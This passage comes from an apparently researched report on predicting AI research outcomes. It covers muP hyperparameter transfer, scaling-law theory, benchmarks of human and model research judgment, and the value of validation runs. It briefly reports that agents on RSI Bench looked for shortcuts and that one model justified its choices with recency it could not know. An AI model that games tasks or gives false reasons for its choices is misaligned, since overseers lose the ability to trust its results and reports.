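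Yang and colleagues reported two flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly handled token positions differently, and the muP model used more precise arithmetic because its training had kept diverging otherwise. These differences may account for some of the lead. The team also did not search for settings at full size, so the test showed that the copied settings were good but not that they were the best available. A smaller translation experiment gave a cleaner comparison. Settings copied from a model a quarter as wide made training diverge under the usual rules, but under muP they did slightly better than settings tuned directly on the larger model with the same compute.

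This was a real forecast, because the rules came from the mathematical limit of infinite width and then worked on a model 168 times larger than the one the team had tuned. The theory covered only width, not depth, batch size or training length. Yang and colleagues found that the best size for the initial weights did not carry over well to deeper models, and they listed weight decay among the settings that the method could not transfer.

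### Depth, batch size and longer training

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) extended the rules in all three directions. For depth, it scales down what each layer adds to the running total, so that a deeper model doesn't accumulate larger changes. One version divides both this contribution and the hidden layers' learning rate by the square root of the factor by which depth grows. Another divides the contribution by the full factor and leaves the learning rate alone. Both versions worked. Depth rules vary more between designs than the width rule does. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a derivation in which the learning rate falls with depth to the power 3/2, so doubling the depth cuts it by a factor of about 2.8.

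To account for batch size, the Apple team treats training as a steady drift plus random noise. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise in each update, and the team's rule then doubles both the learning rate and the weight decay. When the team left the settings unchanged, the best learning rate shifted with both batch size and training length. Training for ten times as many steps at the same batch size calls for a learning rate about three times lower.

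The team then used the rules for a search that would take too much compute on a large model. It tuned the settings separately for 13 kinds of component in a model with 50 million parameters, which then trained 2.3 times as fast as the same model with one group of settings for everything. When the team transferred the settings to a run with about 600 times the compute, the speed-up fell to 1.32 times. Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or the gain really shrinks with scale. The difference matters to developers because imperfect transfer can be fixed. The larger run was only about a ten-thousandth of the size of Reflection's Beam, and the team tested a single dataset and one kind of learning-rate schedule.

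*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption behind muP in language models of up to a billion parameters. muP assumes that each update stays closely aligned with the inputs, while the weights are no more aligned with them than random weights would be. This held only briefly at the start of training. The likely reason is batch size. Each update combined the signals from about a million tokens, far more than the models' width of a few thousand, so the other tokens largely drowned out the signal from any one token.

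Once the assumption fails, wide and narrow models need updates of the same size relative to their weights, but muP still makes the updates smaller in wide models. The rules work in practice because of weight decay. Late in training, the relative size of the updates depends on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. When developers make a model 16 times wider, they commonly divide the learning rate by 16 and multiply the weight decay by 16, which leaves the product unchanged. The updates start out 16 times smaller than they would without muP and gradually return to the same relative size. Kosson and colleagues got much of the benefit of this gentler start from a longer, specially shaped warmup, though it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports research in which muP helps mainly early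 in training and needs adjusted weight decay to keep working.

So the rules predict good settings partly for the wrong reason. That hardly matters to a developer who is widening a familiar design with AdamW, but the rules may fail for anyone who changes the optimizer or the architecture. For example, when Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's settings by a rule suited to AdamW, most of Muon's speed-up disappeared in larger models. Theory supplied the correct rule, but experiments were needed to show that the AdamW rule was wrong for Muon. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid much of the trouble, because its updates could stay equally well matched to the inputs throughout training, but they did not test this.

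Many developers of open models have used versions of muP, and Kosson and colleagues point to signs of similar methods in Llama 4 and Grok-2. This is good evidence that the rules are useful at scale, although no developer has published a frontier-size search showing how close the transferred settings come to the best ones. The rules also make small-scale comparisons between designs fairer, which removes one of the main reasons to distrust such comparisons, but they can't determine which design is better.

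### Where the slope of a scaling law might come from

A theory that predicted the slope would be more valuable, because the slope determines whether an idea's gain grows or shrinks with compute. The best-known theories derive it mainly from properties of the training data.

Bahri and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural scaling laws*, treat training examples as points scattered over a surface, with the model filling in the gaps between them. Halving the gaps takes four times as many points on a two-dimensional surface, and about a thousand times as many with ten dimensions. The error depends on the size of the gaps, so it falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions. In this account, the slope is roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

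Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, think of a model as learning many separate skills, starting with the most commonly needed. If the need for skills falls as a power law from the most common to the rarest, the loss that remains after the model has learned the first n skills also falls as a power law. If that loss shrinks as n^(−0.1), for example, the model has to learn about a thousand times as many skills to halve it. In this account, the slope depends on how quickly skills become rare in the data.

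Both accounts explain why loss follows a power law, but researchers already knew that it did. They can't tell from the shape of the curve which account is right, because very different assumptions lead to the same shape. Barkeshli and colleagues, for instance, found power laws in models trained on random walks over graphs, data with no obvious power law in it.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a forecast. Its derivation applies to a model with plenty of parameters and compute but a limited number of training tokens, P. The derivation has three steps.

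1. Tokens that are further apart are more weakly related. The strength of the relation falls as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them.
2. A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2). The model can only learn relations stronger than this noise, so it can use context up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that remains above its floor falls as n^(−γ). Putting in the usable distance gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

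For a collection of simple children's stories, the team measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a slope of 0.185. With 100 times as much text, the model should be able to use about 14 times as much context, and its reducible loss should fall to 43% of its original value. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted slope was 0.141. Small Transformers trained on the two collections produced curves consistent with both predictions.

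The result is impressive because nobody adjusted the formula to fit those curves. But the prediction still required some training. Long passages almost never repeat, so the team could not measure γ by counting words and instead estimated it from the losses of models it had already trained. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens. The uncertainty was 7% for the stories and 18% for Wikipedia, and even a 5% error in the ratio of two slopes can spoil a long-range forecast of a growing gain.

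The slope apparently depends on architecture as well as data, though most changes of architecture don't alter it. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper slope for the Transformer than for the LSTM on the same text, and they cite an earlier study of speech with the same result. They also cite two studies in which architecture or optimizer made little difference to the slope, and they themselves found little difference between early and modern Transformers.

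The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues covers only the slope in data, so this doesn't refute it. The slope in compute also depends on how quickly loss falls as the model grows. It equals pq/(p + q), where p is the exponent for parameters and q the one for data. Suppose both designs had q = 0.185. An LSTM with p = 0.105 and a Transformer with p = 0.187 would then have the compute slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 0.067 and 0.093. The numbers come from different datasets, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a theory of q could be correct and still fail to predict which design improves faster with compute.

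Cagnetta and colleagues also expect architecture to matter in some cases. Their derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its reach, which they expect shallow networks to fail to do. They suggest that a broad class of deep networks shares the same data-scaling slope, and that an undiscovered design could have a steeper one. In an artificial language with a simple hierarchy, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, already learned from less data than the theory requires.

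### What it would take to rank untried designs

A theory would have to predict both the slope and the height of each architecture's curve of loss against compute to rank two untrained architectures. Even when the slopes are equal, the predicted heights have to be very accurate. With a slope of 0.093, a design that needs 1.4 times less compute to reach the same loss has a reducible loss only 3% lower at equal compute. A theory would have to predict the ratio of the two losses to within half a per cent to detect a 5% change in compute, which Reflection treats as the limit of noise. No existing theory derives these heights from a description of the architecture, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect the heights to differ, perhaps substantially, between designs that share a slope.

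The theory would also have to hold for models trained with realistic settings, and someone would have to add an estimate of the resources each design needs to run on real hardware. Memory calculations can already provide much of that estimate.

A less ambitious theory would still save compute. If it could reliably predict whether a new design has the same slope as the Transformer, developers could use a few small runs to measure the gain from designs that share the slope and keep their larger runs for designs that don't. Developers could trust the theory only after researchers had used it to classify a range of new designs before anyone trained them, including some that turned out worse, and the predictions had held over several orders of magnitude of compute.

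## How well people and models judge research ideas in advance

No theory can yet rank two designs that nobody has trained. Developers have far more ideas than they can test, so they rely on research judgment to choose among them. Since 2025, several groups have measured this judgment by asking people and language models to predict the results of real experiments.

### Three ways to score a prediction

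The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often a judge, human or machine, correctly predicts which of two ideas will do better. Random guessing scores about 50%. Every pair counts equally, so a judge gets as much credit for separating two nearly equal ideas as for recognising a breakthrough.

Asking a judge to predict how much each idea will change the result gives more information than asking which of two ideas is better. R², the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, measures how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, R² determines the pairwise accuracy, which is ½ + arcsin(√R²)/π. An R² of 0.1 corresponds to picking the better idea in 60% of pairs, 0.5 to 75%, and 0.9 to 90%.

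R² does not depend on the scale of the predictions, so a judge that predicted exactly half of every real change would score a perfect 1. Calibration measures whether a developer can use the predictions without correcting them. A judge is well calibrated if the ideas it expects to lower the loss by 0.02 lower it by 0.02 on average.

### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues (not the Wen team that compared optimizers) built the first benchmark for predicting AI research results. They collected pairs of ideas that a single conference paper had tested on the same benchmarks, such as two methods of tricking a model into breaking its rules. They used 6,000 pairs to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or train it further, to predict such results, and gave it a search tool for older papers. They then tested it on 1,585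 pairs in which at least one idea was published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the winning idea 51.9% of the time, no better than chance, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well. Fine-tuning on thousands of past results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 77%. Fine-tuning it to write out its reasoning first gave no improvement.

The human comparison used 45 difficult pairs on language-model topics and 25 researchers, five for each topic. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers on each topic, picked with hindsight, were right on 27 in total. Each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence that the task is hard for people than that the model is better at it. The researchers also spent only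 nine minutes on each pair, and a research lead deciding what to run next usually knows far more about the project.

Published papers mostly report methods that beat their baselines, so a model could score well by learning which of two descriptions sounds like the authors' own idea. Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. Their system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, and it remained accurate when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. For 34 of these, accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

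A better safeguard is to use unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of the 33 usable cases, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The result is encouraging, but it covers only a few dozen ideas, all of which involved prompting a model rather than training one.

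Much smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained 8-billion-parameter models to pick the right idea in each pair. A model got credit only if it picked the right idea with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The best trained model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without training on the task.

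That test was fairly easy because the training and test ideas came from the same years and often from the same leaderboards, so the model could learn which kinds of methods tend to do well on each leaderboard. On 705 newer pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%. Picking one idea at random from each pair and sticking to that choice would score 50%. On the pairs collected by Wen and colleagues, though, a trained version reached 67.5%, so some of the skill carries over to ideas from other sources. Less reassuringly, one version often justified its choice by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

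### Predicting the size of the change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked for numerical predictions. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the best predictor. The tasks included identifying dog breeds and estimating taxi fares. For each competition, they started from a middling solution and had three language models propose changes, one at a time, and then implement them. The models were told to aim half of their ideas at improving the score and half at worsening it, using changes that a competent researcher might suggest in good faith. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results.

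The team then gave five models the current code, its score, the idea and the exact code change, and had them predict the new score. Because the tasks use different metrics, the team divided every score change by the typical spread of score changes on that task. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Direction right | R² | Predicted change per unit of real change | Real change per unit of predicted change |
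|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Every model underestimated the large effects. When an idea improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. A sensible forecaster would also underestimate large effects, although Bansal and colleagues treat this as poor calibration. A judge who can't tell which promising ideas will have large effects should predict a moderate effect for all of them. A perfectly calibrated judge with an R² of 0.49 would predict only 0.49 units for each unit of real change, and Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one unit, the real improvement averaged about 0.8. A developer who uses these forecasts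 should therefore shrink them slightly, even though the models underestimated the biggest improvements.

Prediction accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for experiments on classifying abusive comments and 0.39 for those on classifying dog breeds. One dog-breed experiment penalised large parameters in the initial classifier ten times more heavily. Opus 5.5 predicted that this change would worsen the score by 1.3 units, but the score improved by 1.0.

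The experiment may overstate the models' ability to judge ideas because half of the ideas were meant to make results worse. That widens the range of outcomes and makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than in a real queue, where every proposal is meant to help. But the team ran each idea only once, so some of the variation the models failed to predict was due to chance.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated how much of the error in predicting experiment results is due to luck. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from four research tasks, given the earlier experiments in the same project. Jaffe and Sherburn measured each error relative to the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. They also reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds, and calculated that even a judge who knew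 the true average result would be wrong by 0.21. The best current models' error is about halfway between these two figures. The models are probably slightly closer to the limit than this suggests, because the estimate of luck leaves out differences in how a programmer might implement the same description. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

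### How many runs judgment saves

R² has a convenient interpretation for a developer who wants the best idea out of many. Suppose that the gains of N ideas follow a bell curve with a spread of σ. The best of them will on average lie m·σ above the average idea, where m is 1.54 for ten ideas, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. A judge's favourite stands out from the other predictions by just as many spreads, but only part of that lead is real. The real part is the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is √R². The favourite's expected gain is therefore

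√R² · m · σ

and its share of the best idea's gain is √R². Bansal and colleagues calculate that an R² of 0.49 captures 70% of the best idea's gain, and that Kimi K3's 0.13 captures 36%.

We can convert this into a number of runs by comparing the judge with a researcher who picks several ideas at random, tries them all and keeps the best. The table shows how many ideas that researcher must try to match one run of the judge's favourite.

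| Ideas to choose from | Judge with R² of 0.13 | Judge with R² of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 5 | about 50 |

If a judge as good as Opus 5.5 picks the best of a hundred ideas, running that one idea is worth about as much as running sixteen chosen blindly. Most of the benefit depends on having many ideas to choose from, which language models can now supply cheaply. But the returns diminish quickly, and going from a hundred ideas to a thousand raises the expected gain from the judge's top pick by only 29%.

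The same model can be used to estimate how selection by a judge affects p, the share of tested ideas that work. In the example from the first section, one idea in ten worked, and a budget of one frontier run covered fifteen tests and yielded 1.5 improvements. Suppose the developer instead generates 150 ideas and tests only the fifteen that the judge ranks highest. With an R² of 0.49, about 47% of those fifteen will be among the best tenth, and the same budget yields seven improvements. With an R² of 0.13, it yields between three and four. Each improvement then takes much less compute, entirely because of better selection, since the tests are no smaller than before.

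These figures are optimistic because of two assumptions. First, the formula measures gains relative to the average idea, but a developer cares about gains over the existing recipe, and the average idea often makes things worse. If the average idea is one σ worse than the existing recipe, the judge's top pick out of a hundred achieves 50% of the best idea's improvement instead of 70%. Second, the formula assumes that the value of ideas follows a bell curve, which has few extreme values. If a handful of ideas are worth more than all the others combined, as the Transformer was, the outcome depends mainly on whether the judge recognises those few, and a correlation measured on ordinary ideas is little evidence of that.

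Foster, Al Omari and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this kind of selection in *AI Research Preference Models*, using an automated researcher that had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At every step the researcher wrote fifteen candidate programs, and a language model chose which one to run. The average score was 0.711, compared with 0.684 when the choice was random. Running all fifteen at every step and keeping the best would have given 0.748, not counting the extra hours, so the model's judgment alone achieved 42% of the possible gain. When the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729, or 70% of the possible gain, even though the pilots used part of the 24 hours. With or without pilots, the researcher needed about 15 hours to match the score it reached in 24 hours with random choice.

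Judgment can also reduce the number of training runs that need to be finished. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and showed language models the settings, the code and the first 20% of each training curve. In ten groups of pretraining runs, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol picked gave a final loss close to the best in the group. Continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark would have taken about 50% to 75% more training to get equally close. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model's forecasts were no better than choosing the run that was ahead at that point.

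The models were poor at predicting which runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. No method caught half of the failures in advance, except one that used the same criterion by which many of the runs had been labelled as failures. This is a serious weakness if judgment is to replace large runs, because detecting unexpected instability is one of the main reasons for doing them.

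### Judgment over a whole project

Research also involves deciding what to try after a disappointing result and when to stop. To measure this separately from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn have one model design and interpret experiments while a second model, the same for every participant, writes the code. At least two human experts worked on each of the eight tasks under the same rules, with 40 hours on one H100 processor. The score is the compute the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result. A model that scores 2 matches the best expert with half the experiment running time.

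Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. By this measure, the leading model already has better experimental judgment than the experts on problems with a clear goal and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, models had to work out what counted as progress, and the scores of two earlier models fell by roughly half.

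The experts still took more care than the models to separate real gains from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the first experiment measured how much results varied by chance, and the researchers later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A developer who mistakes luck for a gain will keep testing a useless idea at larger and larger scales. None of the 540 final submissions that the team classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

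*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, reports results for 13 leading models on 45 research tasks contributed by about 60 AI researchers. Each task comes with a working baseline and up to 12 hours of H100 time. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 100 means the best theoretically possible result. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7, up from 24.9 for GPT-6 Astra about a month earlier. No model averaged more than 6.2 on the pretraining tasks. Yi and Gosai attribute the low scores partly to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts.

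The low scores on pretraining, the area where large runs matter most, are hard to interpret as evidence against automated judgment. The scale measures progress toward a theoretical best, which can be zero loss, a level no language model can reach. On the made-up curve from the first section, for example, a baseline trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss of 2.70. Closing 6.2% of the distance to zero would lower the loss to 2.53, and the old recipe would need 3.4 times as much compute to reach that loss. A developer would be delighted with such a gain. The low scores show that agents remain far from a theoretical limit, and human researchers might be far from it as well.

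### Will the idea survive at a larger scale?

All of these studies test whether a judge can predict an experiment's result at the scale at which it was run, and those scales were small. The Kaggle runs had to finish within 15 minutes, and each TasteVal project had a single processor. A developer deciding whether to skip a validation run already knows that the idea works on small models and needs to predict whether the gain will last at larger scale. That requires knowing how f(C), the gain as a function of compute, changes as C grows, but the studies only test whether a judge can guess f at one value of C.

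A judge that predicts the results of small experiments well could easily fail to predict the results of large ones. It might learn from thousands of small experiments that a certain kind of change usually helps, but have no way of knowing that the change stops helping in a model a hundred times larger. The small experiments may even mislead it. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are the most sensitive to tuning, so a record of hastily tuned small runs will contain many apparent gains and losses that come from the tuning rather than the ideas.

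*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, 2026) is the closest attempt at training judgment across scales. It trains research agents to draw general principles from experiments that use little compute and apply them to pick good configurations for experiments that use much more. The training environment covers four kinds of language-model experiment and contains results that took more than a million GPU-hours to produce. This is the right kind of data, but the agents use it to choose configurations rather than to judge whether a new architecture or optimizer will keep its advantage at larger scale.

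In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the results of experiments on models with 100 to 153 million parameters and asked it to predict how other changes would affect a model with 190 million. The results helped it rank the changes, raising the rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.78 (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 a random one), but its predictions of the size of each effect became slightly less accurate. Because the models differed in size by less than a factor of two, the test reveals little about whether effects found in small models hold in much larger ones.

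A proper test would need a long list of ideas that had worked on small models, with each idea's result in a large run. Judges would see only the small-scale results, and their predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a fitted curve. Outsiders can't assemble such a list, because few ideas have public results at both scales, and even these can be disputed, as the studies of Muon were. Developers with scaling ladders have the data. Reflection made a judgment of this kind when it kept nine tiers of web text although its largest test runs favoured six, and the Khatri team made one when it kept an apparently redundant component in reinforcement learning. But companies seldom publish the judgments that prove wrong, so outsiders can't tell how often such judgments are right.

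### Whether judgment feeds on experiments

The researcher Oliver Sourbut thinks good research judgment comes mainly from experience of experiments. If it came from intelligence alone, a company could get more of it by running more or cleverer AI researchers. On Sourbut's view, taste and compute multiply each other, since twice the compute allows twice as many experiments, and twice the taste makes each one twice as likely to be useful. But researchers and teams gain taste only by observing experiments, directly or through others. They also lose it over time, partly because people forget, but more because lessons learned on one generation of models apply less and less to later ones.

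Experiments then both produce findings and keep the researchers' taste up to date, so a company short of compute gets fewer findings and its researchers' taste falls out of date. According to Sourbut, hiring more people doesn't help much unless they learn more from each experiment, and thinking for longer doesn't help much either, because its returns diminish steeply. The selection formula above supports the claim about diminishing returns for the simplest kind of thinking, generating more proposals and picking the best. The expected gain then grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of proposals. Sourbut accepts that real reasoning can do better, since a researcher can also refine earlier proposals.

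Tom Davidson, who raised the objection to Josephson's argument described earlier, agrees that experience will be a bottleneck but does not expect it to cause long delays, because copies of an AI system can share everything they learn. If it takes 1,000 experiments to move the frontier forward one step, a human expert might follow ten of them closely, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000. Davidson thinks AI systems could gather more relevant experience in under a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, even counting only experience from near the frontier.

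Sourbut largely accepts this, but adds that people also learn from their colleagues' experiments, probably quite efficiently within one company. The advantage over a good team would then be well below a hundredfold. The two share much the same picture of how taste works, and Sourbut sees the remaining disagreement as being about the size of the effects.

There is now good evidence that records of past experiments improve judgment. Wang and colleagues assembled 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 H100-hours. They asked Opus 5 to rank new experiments in five research settings, and giving it the results of earlier experiments from the same setting raised its average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. When they compared 13 language models in one of these settings, the worst model with records (0.64) did better than the best model without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort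 from the lowest level to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when models forecast training curves. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error by 39%, and a larger archive of runs helped because it was more likely to contain a close match. Letting models write code, fit curves and search the literature added little.

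Extra reasoning can still help. In the Kaggle experiments, where the judges had no records for the task, Bansal and colleagues found that it raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49. By the formula for selection, that raises the gain from the judge's favourite idea from 59% to 70% of the gain from the best one. The extra reasoning made little difference to the two weakest models. It seems to help a capable judge that has no records for the task, but it is a poor substitute for those records when they exist.

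Pooling also works across settings, as Davidson's argument requires. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 records only from other pretraining projects, the average correlation between its predictions and the results on a new project rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Simple statistical methods that used the same records did worse than Opus 5 did with no records, because they could not adapt the lessons to a new recipe. For example, adding the Muon optimizer had mostly helped in the other projects, so a method based on the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would help in a project called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the drop in performance almost exactly without seeing any records.

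The best evidence that judgment becomes less reliable as the ideas being judged change comes from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a model to propose improvements to other language models. Testing every proposal could have taken about 25,600 training runs, so they had a second model, the judge, predict each proposal's gain from a set of real results, and rewarded the first model according to those predictions. As the first model learned, its proposals became increasingly unlike any in those results. A judge whose set of results was never updated ended up ranking the proposals worse than random. The rankings stayed largely reliable when the team regularly tested some of the judge's top-rated proposals and added the results to its set.

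This supports Sourbut's claim that fresh experiments are needed and Davidson's that a small number may be enough. The updated judge started from 100 real results, and the whole procedure used a third fewer resources for experiments than producing 300 real results would have. The test was also harsher than ordinary research in one way, because training pushed the first model towards proposals that the judge overrated. Human researchers who read the same papers as everyone else lose track of what works more slowly.

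But all the experiments in these archives were small enough to run by the hundred. Results are scarcer near the frontier. If a company makes ten large validation runs in a year, a thousand copies of an AI researcher will still have only ten results to learn which ideas work at that scale. Pooling results lets the copies learn from more experiments than one researcher could follow, which helps a lot with small runs but hardly at all with large ones, because there are so few.

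## When skipping the large run is the better decision

A developer can sensibly act on imperfect judgment if a validation run is expensive enough. The run's result is valuable only when it changes a decision. Whether to skip the run therefore depends on how much it costs, how much harm a mistake would do, and how many mistakes judgment alone would prevent.

### A worked example

Take an invented idea, with costs and benefits in units where the final training run costs 100.

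| Effect on the final model | Probability | Value if adopted | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 40% | +30 | +12 |
| Does nothing | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Hurts | 20% | −30 | −6 |
| Ruins the run | 5% | −100 | −5 |

A developer who adopts the idea untested gains 12 − 6 − 5 = 1 on average. With a perfect test that costs 10, the developer adopts the idea only if it helps and gains 12 − 10 = 2 on average. The test is slightly better at that price, but it would not be worth buying for more than 11, the average loss it prevents.

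Suppose the developer also has free judgment, which screens out a share q of the harmful cases and never rejects a good idea. Adopting whatever passes is worth 12 − 11(1 − q). This is better than running the test that costs 10 if q is above 1/11, or about 9%, so even poor judgment is good enough. But if the test costs only 1, testing is worth 11, and judgment has to screen out more than 10/11 of the harmful cases, or about 91%, to do better. The cheaper an informative test is, the better judgment must be to replace it, so better methods of extrapolating from small runs make it harder for judgment to replace testing altogether.

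Real judges also reject good ideas. In Bansal and colleagues' Kaggle experiments, the best model correctly predicted the direction of a change 82% of the time. If a judge were right about 82% of good ideas and 82% of harmful ones, following its advice would be worth 12 × 0.82 − 11 × 0.18, or about 7.9. A perfect test would be worth the same after subtracting 4.1 for running it.

The rare disasters matter a great deal here. If judgment screened out every idea that merely hurts but none that ruins the run, following it without a test would be worth 7, and a perfect test that uses less than 5 would still be better. Models have so far been poor at predicting failed runs. But a developer who watches the final run closely may not lose all of it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team had to restart training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, after 1 trillion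 of its 11 trillion tokens. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, or 17% of the main run. If a disaster in the example lost 17 instead of 100, untested adoption would be worth about 5, and the test that uses 10 would no longer be worthwhile.

### What tests cost in practice

The SmolLM3 team ran over 100 tests, which took 115,200 GPU-hours, or 42% of the main run's GPU-hours. The average test therefore came to about 0.4 in the example's units. The standard test, which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, took eight H100 processors about a day and a half and came to about 0.1. Training the full-size model on 100 billion tokens came to about 0.9. Judgment would have to screen out 96% of the harmful cases to replace a perfect test at 0.4.

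A small test can be the better choice even if it misses some harmful changes. In the example, a test that costs 1 and detects 60% of the harmful cases is worth 6.6, while the perfect test, which costs 10, is worth 2. Hugging Face has found that developers can confidently rule out a change that hurts a small model, but need a longer test for one that helps. That rule is reasonable for most changes, though it would wrongly eliminate ideas that do worse at small scale but better at large scale, or that show no sign of success at small scale.

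A series of small runs can also use more compute than it seems. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) shrinks the model and its data together, so a half-scale run uses a quarter of the compute of a full one. Five runs at 10% to 50% of full scale use 55% of the compute of a full run, far more than any test of the invented idea is worth. Without the two largest runs, the series would use 14%. Some companies have to use smaller runs because the processors they set aside for experiments can't hold the full-size model in memory.

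### Why the best result disappoints

When a developer tests many ideas and picks the one with the best result, its true gain is usually smaller than its measured gain. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours ideas that were lucky in testing as well as ideas that are good.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero and are measured with noise of standard deviation 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The overstatement shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. The figures below come from the 2007 correction to their paper. The original had understated the curse.

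| True gap between neighbouring options | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The winner's curse gets worse with more options. Suppose a developer tests 100 ideas whose true gains in compute average zero and have a standard deviation of 3%, using small runs whose noise has a standard deviation of 5%. The idea with the largest measured gain will show about 15%, but its true gain will be only about 4%. The usual remedy is to multiply every measured gain by the share of the variance that comes from true differences between ideas, here 9/(9 + 25), or 26%.

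This error is easy to mistake for a failure to scale. The winner's true gain was 4% even on the small model, so a test on a larger model will also show about 4%, and the developer could easily conclude that most of the 15% gain disappeared with size. Some ideas that looked good on small models but disappointed on large ones were probably just lucky the first time, though nobody has published an estimate of how many. A developer can check by repeating the winning small run with new random seeds, which takes very little compute.

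A small run can identify the best option and still overstate its benefit. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for this overstatement in simulated experiments. Choosing the option with the highest raw result worked well, but the corrections mattered for estimating how much the winner was worth. A developer with a well-optimised recipe needs that estimate, because most proposed changes will do nothing and switching takes effort. But corrections also add noise, sometimes so much that the developer can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing recipe. When the options were nearly equal, the least biased estimates came from using separate data to choose the winner and to measure it, which is much like repeating the small run.

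### Testing several ideas in one run

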